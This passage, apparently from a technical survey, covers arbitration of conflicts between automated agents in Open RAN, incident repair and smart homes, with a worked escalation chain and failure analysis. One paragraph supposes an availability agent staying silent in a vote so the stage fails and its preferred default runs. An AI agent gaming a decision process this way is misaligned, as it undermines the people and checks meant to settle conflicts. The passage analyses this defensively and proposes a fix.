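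Compared with a fixed ranking, this raised the data rate from 76.8 to 80.2 megabits per second and reduced the share of decisions made while the signal was below the minimum from 78.5% to 58.2%. Wadud and colleagues also claim 30% fewer interventions, because in one run the program intervened fully in 280 of 400 conflicts, while the fixed ranking did so in all 400. However, the program delayed another 101 conflicts and withheld the power cut each time. If those count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

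The limit on delays prevents the program from postponing a conflict forever, but it also forces the program to make some decisions on weak evidence. An earlier version, in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), intervened when the estimated benefit clearly outweighed the drawbacks. In simulations, it made 47.6% of its interventions only because it had used up its two delays, and these had about a fifth of the estimated benefit of the others. Wadud and colleagues note that the limit doesn't help when the program wrongly tolerates a harmful conflict, which is another undetected failure. Intervening every time would have produced a higher total estimated benefit, but with five times as many interventions. These estimates all come from the program's own scoring, since the simulation didn't feed the program's decisions back into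 the network.

### One failure through a complete chain

Suppose the web service has a chain of five links. When it fails at noon, the security agent holds the deployment lock and the availability agent holds the router lock, but neither has started a repair. The arbiter opens case 71 and records everything under that number.

| Link | What happens | What the arbiter logs | Locks |
|---|---|---|---|
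| Hard limit, 12:00 | The standby site is healthy and none of the three repairs would disable it, so all three pass. | The proposals, the monitoring data and the result of each check | An agent whose repair failed the check would release its lock. Here, both agents keep theirs. |
| Owner, 12:00 | The release agent owns the installed version and the availability agent owns the router, so no single owner can decide. | The owner of each resource and the reason for moving on | Both agents release their locks. The lock service reserves both for the repair that case 71 selects. |
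| Vote, 12:00 to 12:02 | Each repair gets one vote. | Each vote, its time of arrival and the version of the model that cast it | None to release |
| Person, 12:02 to 12:12 | Neither of two engineers answers. | What each request contained and when it went out | None to release |
| Default action, 12:12 | The availability agent switches traffic to the standby site. | The command, the predicted result and the measured error rate | The agent takes both locks, then releases them at 12:14, when monitoring confirms that customers have a working service. |

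If the conflict had been only between the restart and the rollback, the chain would have ended at the second link, because both repairs change something the release agent owns.

The agents release their locks before the vote because the remaining links are slow. The reservation should expire by itself, say at 12:20, in case the arbiter crashes. A separate timer should then start the default action.

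The arbiter has to repeat the first check just before the switch, since the standby site may have failed in the twelve minutes since noon. If it has, the arbiter uses its second default, such as the restart. If the switch goes ahead but errors continue after 12:14, the arbiter opens case 72 and rules out the switch. It should also collect new votes, because the old ones were based on the assumption that the switch might work.

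Every link in this chain stayed within its time limit, yet customers waited 14 minutes for a repair that takes two. The operators should set a limit for the whole chain as well as for each link. Running the easily undone switch first would also have avoided most of the wait.

### Faults that chaining adds

An agent may gain by making a stage fail. In the chain above, the default action is the availability agent's first choice. If the other two agents agree on a rollback but the rules require all three to vote, the availability agent can stay silent and get its switch unless an engineer answers. Accepting two votes out of three removes that opportunity. An agent could also submit a proposal so long or badly formed that a language-model arbiter can't process it. The system should discard that proposal and run the same stage with the remaining proposals. Xia and colleagues' arbiter discards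 malformed and expired proposals and never waits for a language model to reply, so neither kind of proposal can stall it.

Two stages can also issue commands at once. Suppose two agents vote for the restart, but the program that counts the votes pauses at 12:01. The arbiter treats the vote as failed and calls an engineer, who orders a rollback at 12:05. At 12:06 the counting program resumes and orders the restart, halfway through the rollback. To prevent this, the arbiter can give each stage a higher number than the last, as with fencing tokens, and the servers can reject commands from a stage that a later one has replaced. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses leases for a similar purpose in a smart home, rejecting stale or unauthorised commands before they reach a device. The paper demonstrates this in a live scenario, which shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

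Finally, stages that use the same language model can fail together. If the first arbiter gives no answer in 1% of conflicts, and half of those failures are outages at the company that runs its model, a fallback that depends on the same company leaves about 0.5% of conflicts unanswered. That is fifty times the 0.01% calculated earlier. A checking model is also less effective if it makes the same mistakes as the arbiter. If it shares the mistakes behind half of the wrong answers, wrong answers get through in 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55% of conflicts instead of 0.1%.

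In *SHACR*, one language model analyses the conflict, proposes the repair and writes the explanation that the user reads before approving the repair. A wrong diagnosis can mislead the user as well, so a user who relies on the model isn't an independent check.

The last two stages in *S5-SHB Agent* avoid this problem because they don't need a language model. But most of the agents that issue commands do, so an outage could stop all of them except the anomaly detector, which uses other machine-learning methods. Simple rules in the devices would still respond to smoke and gas, and correct the temperature if it rose above 30°C or fell below 16°C.
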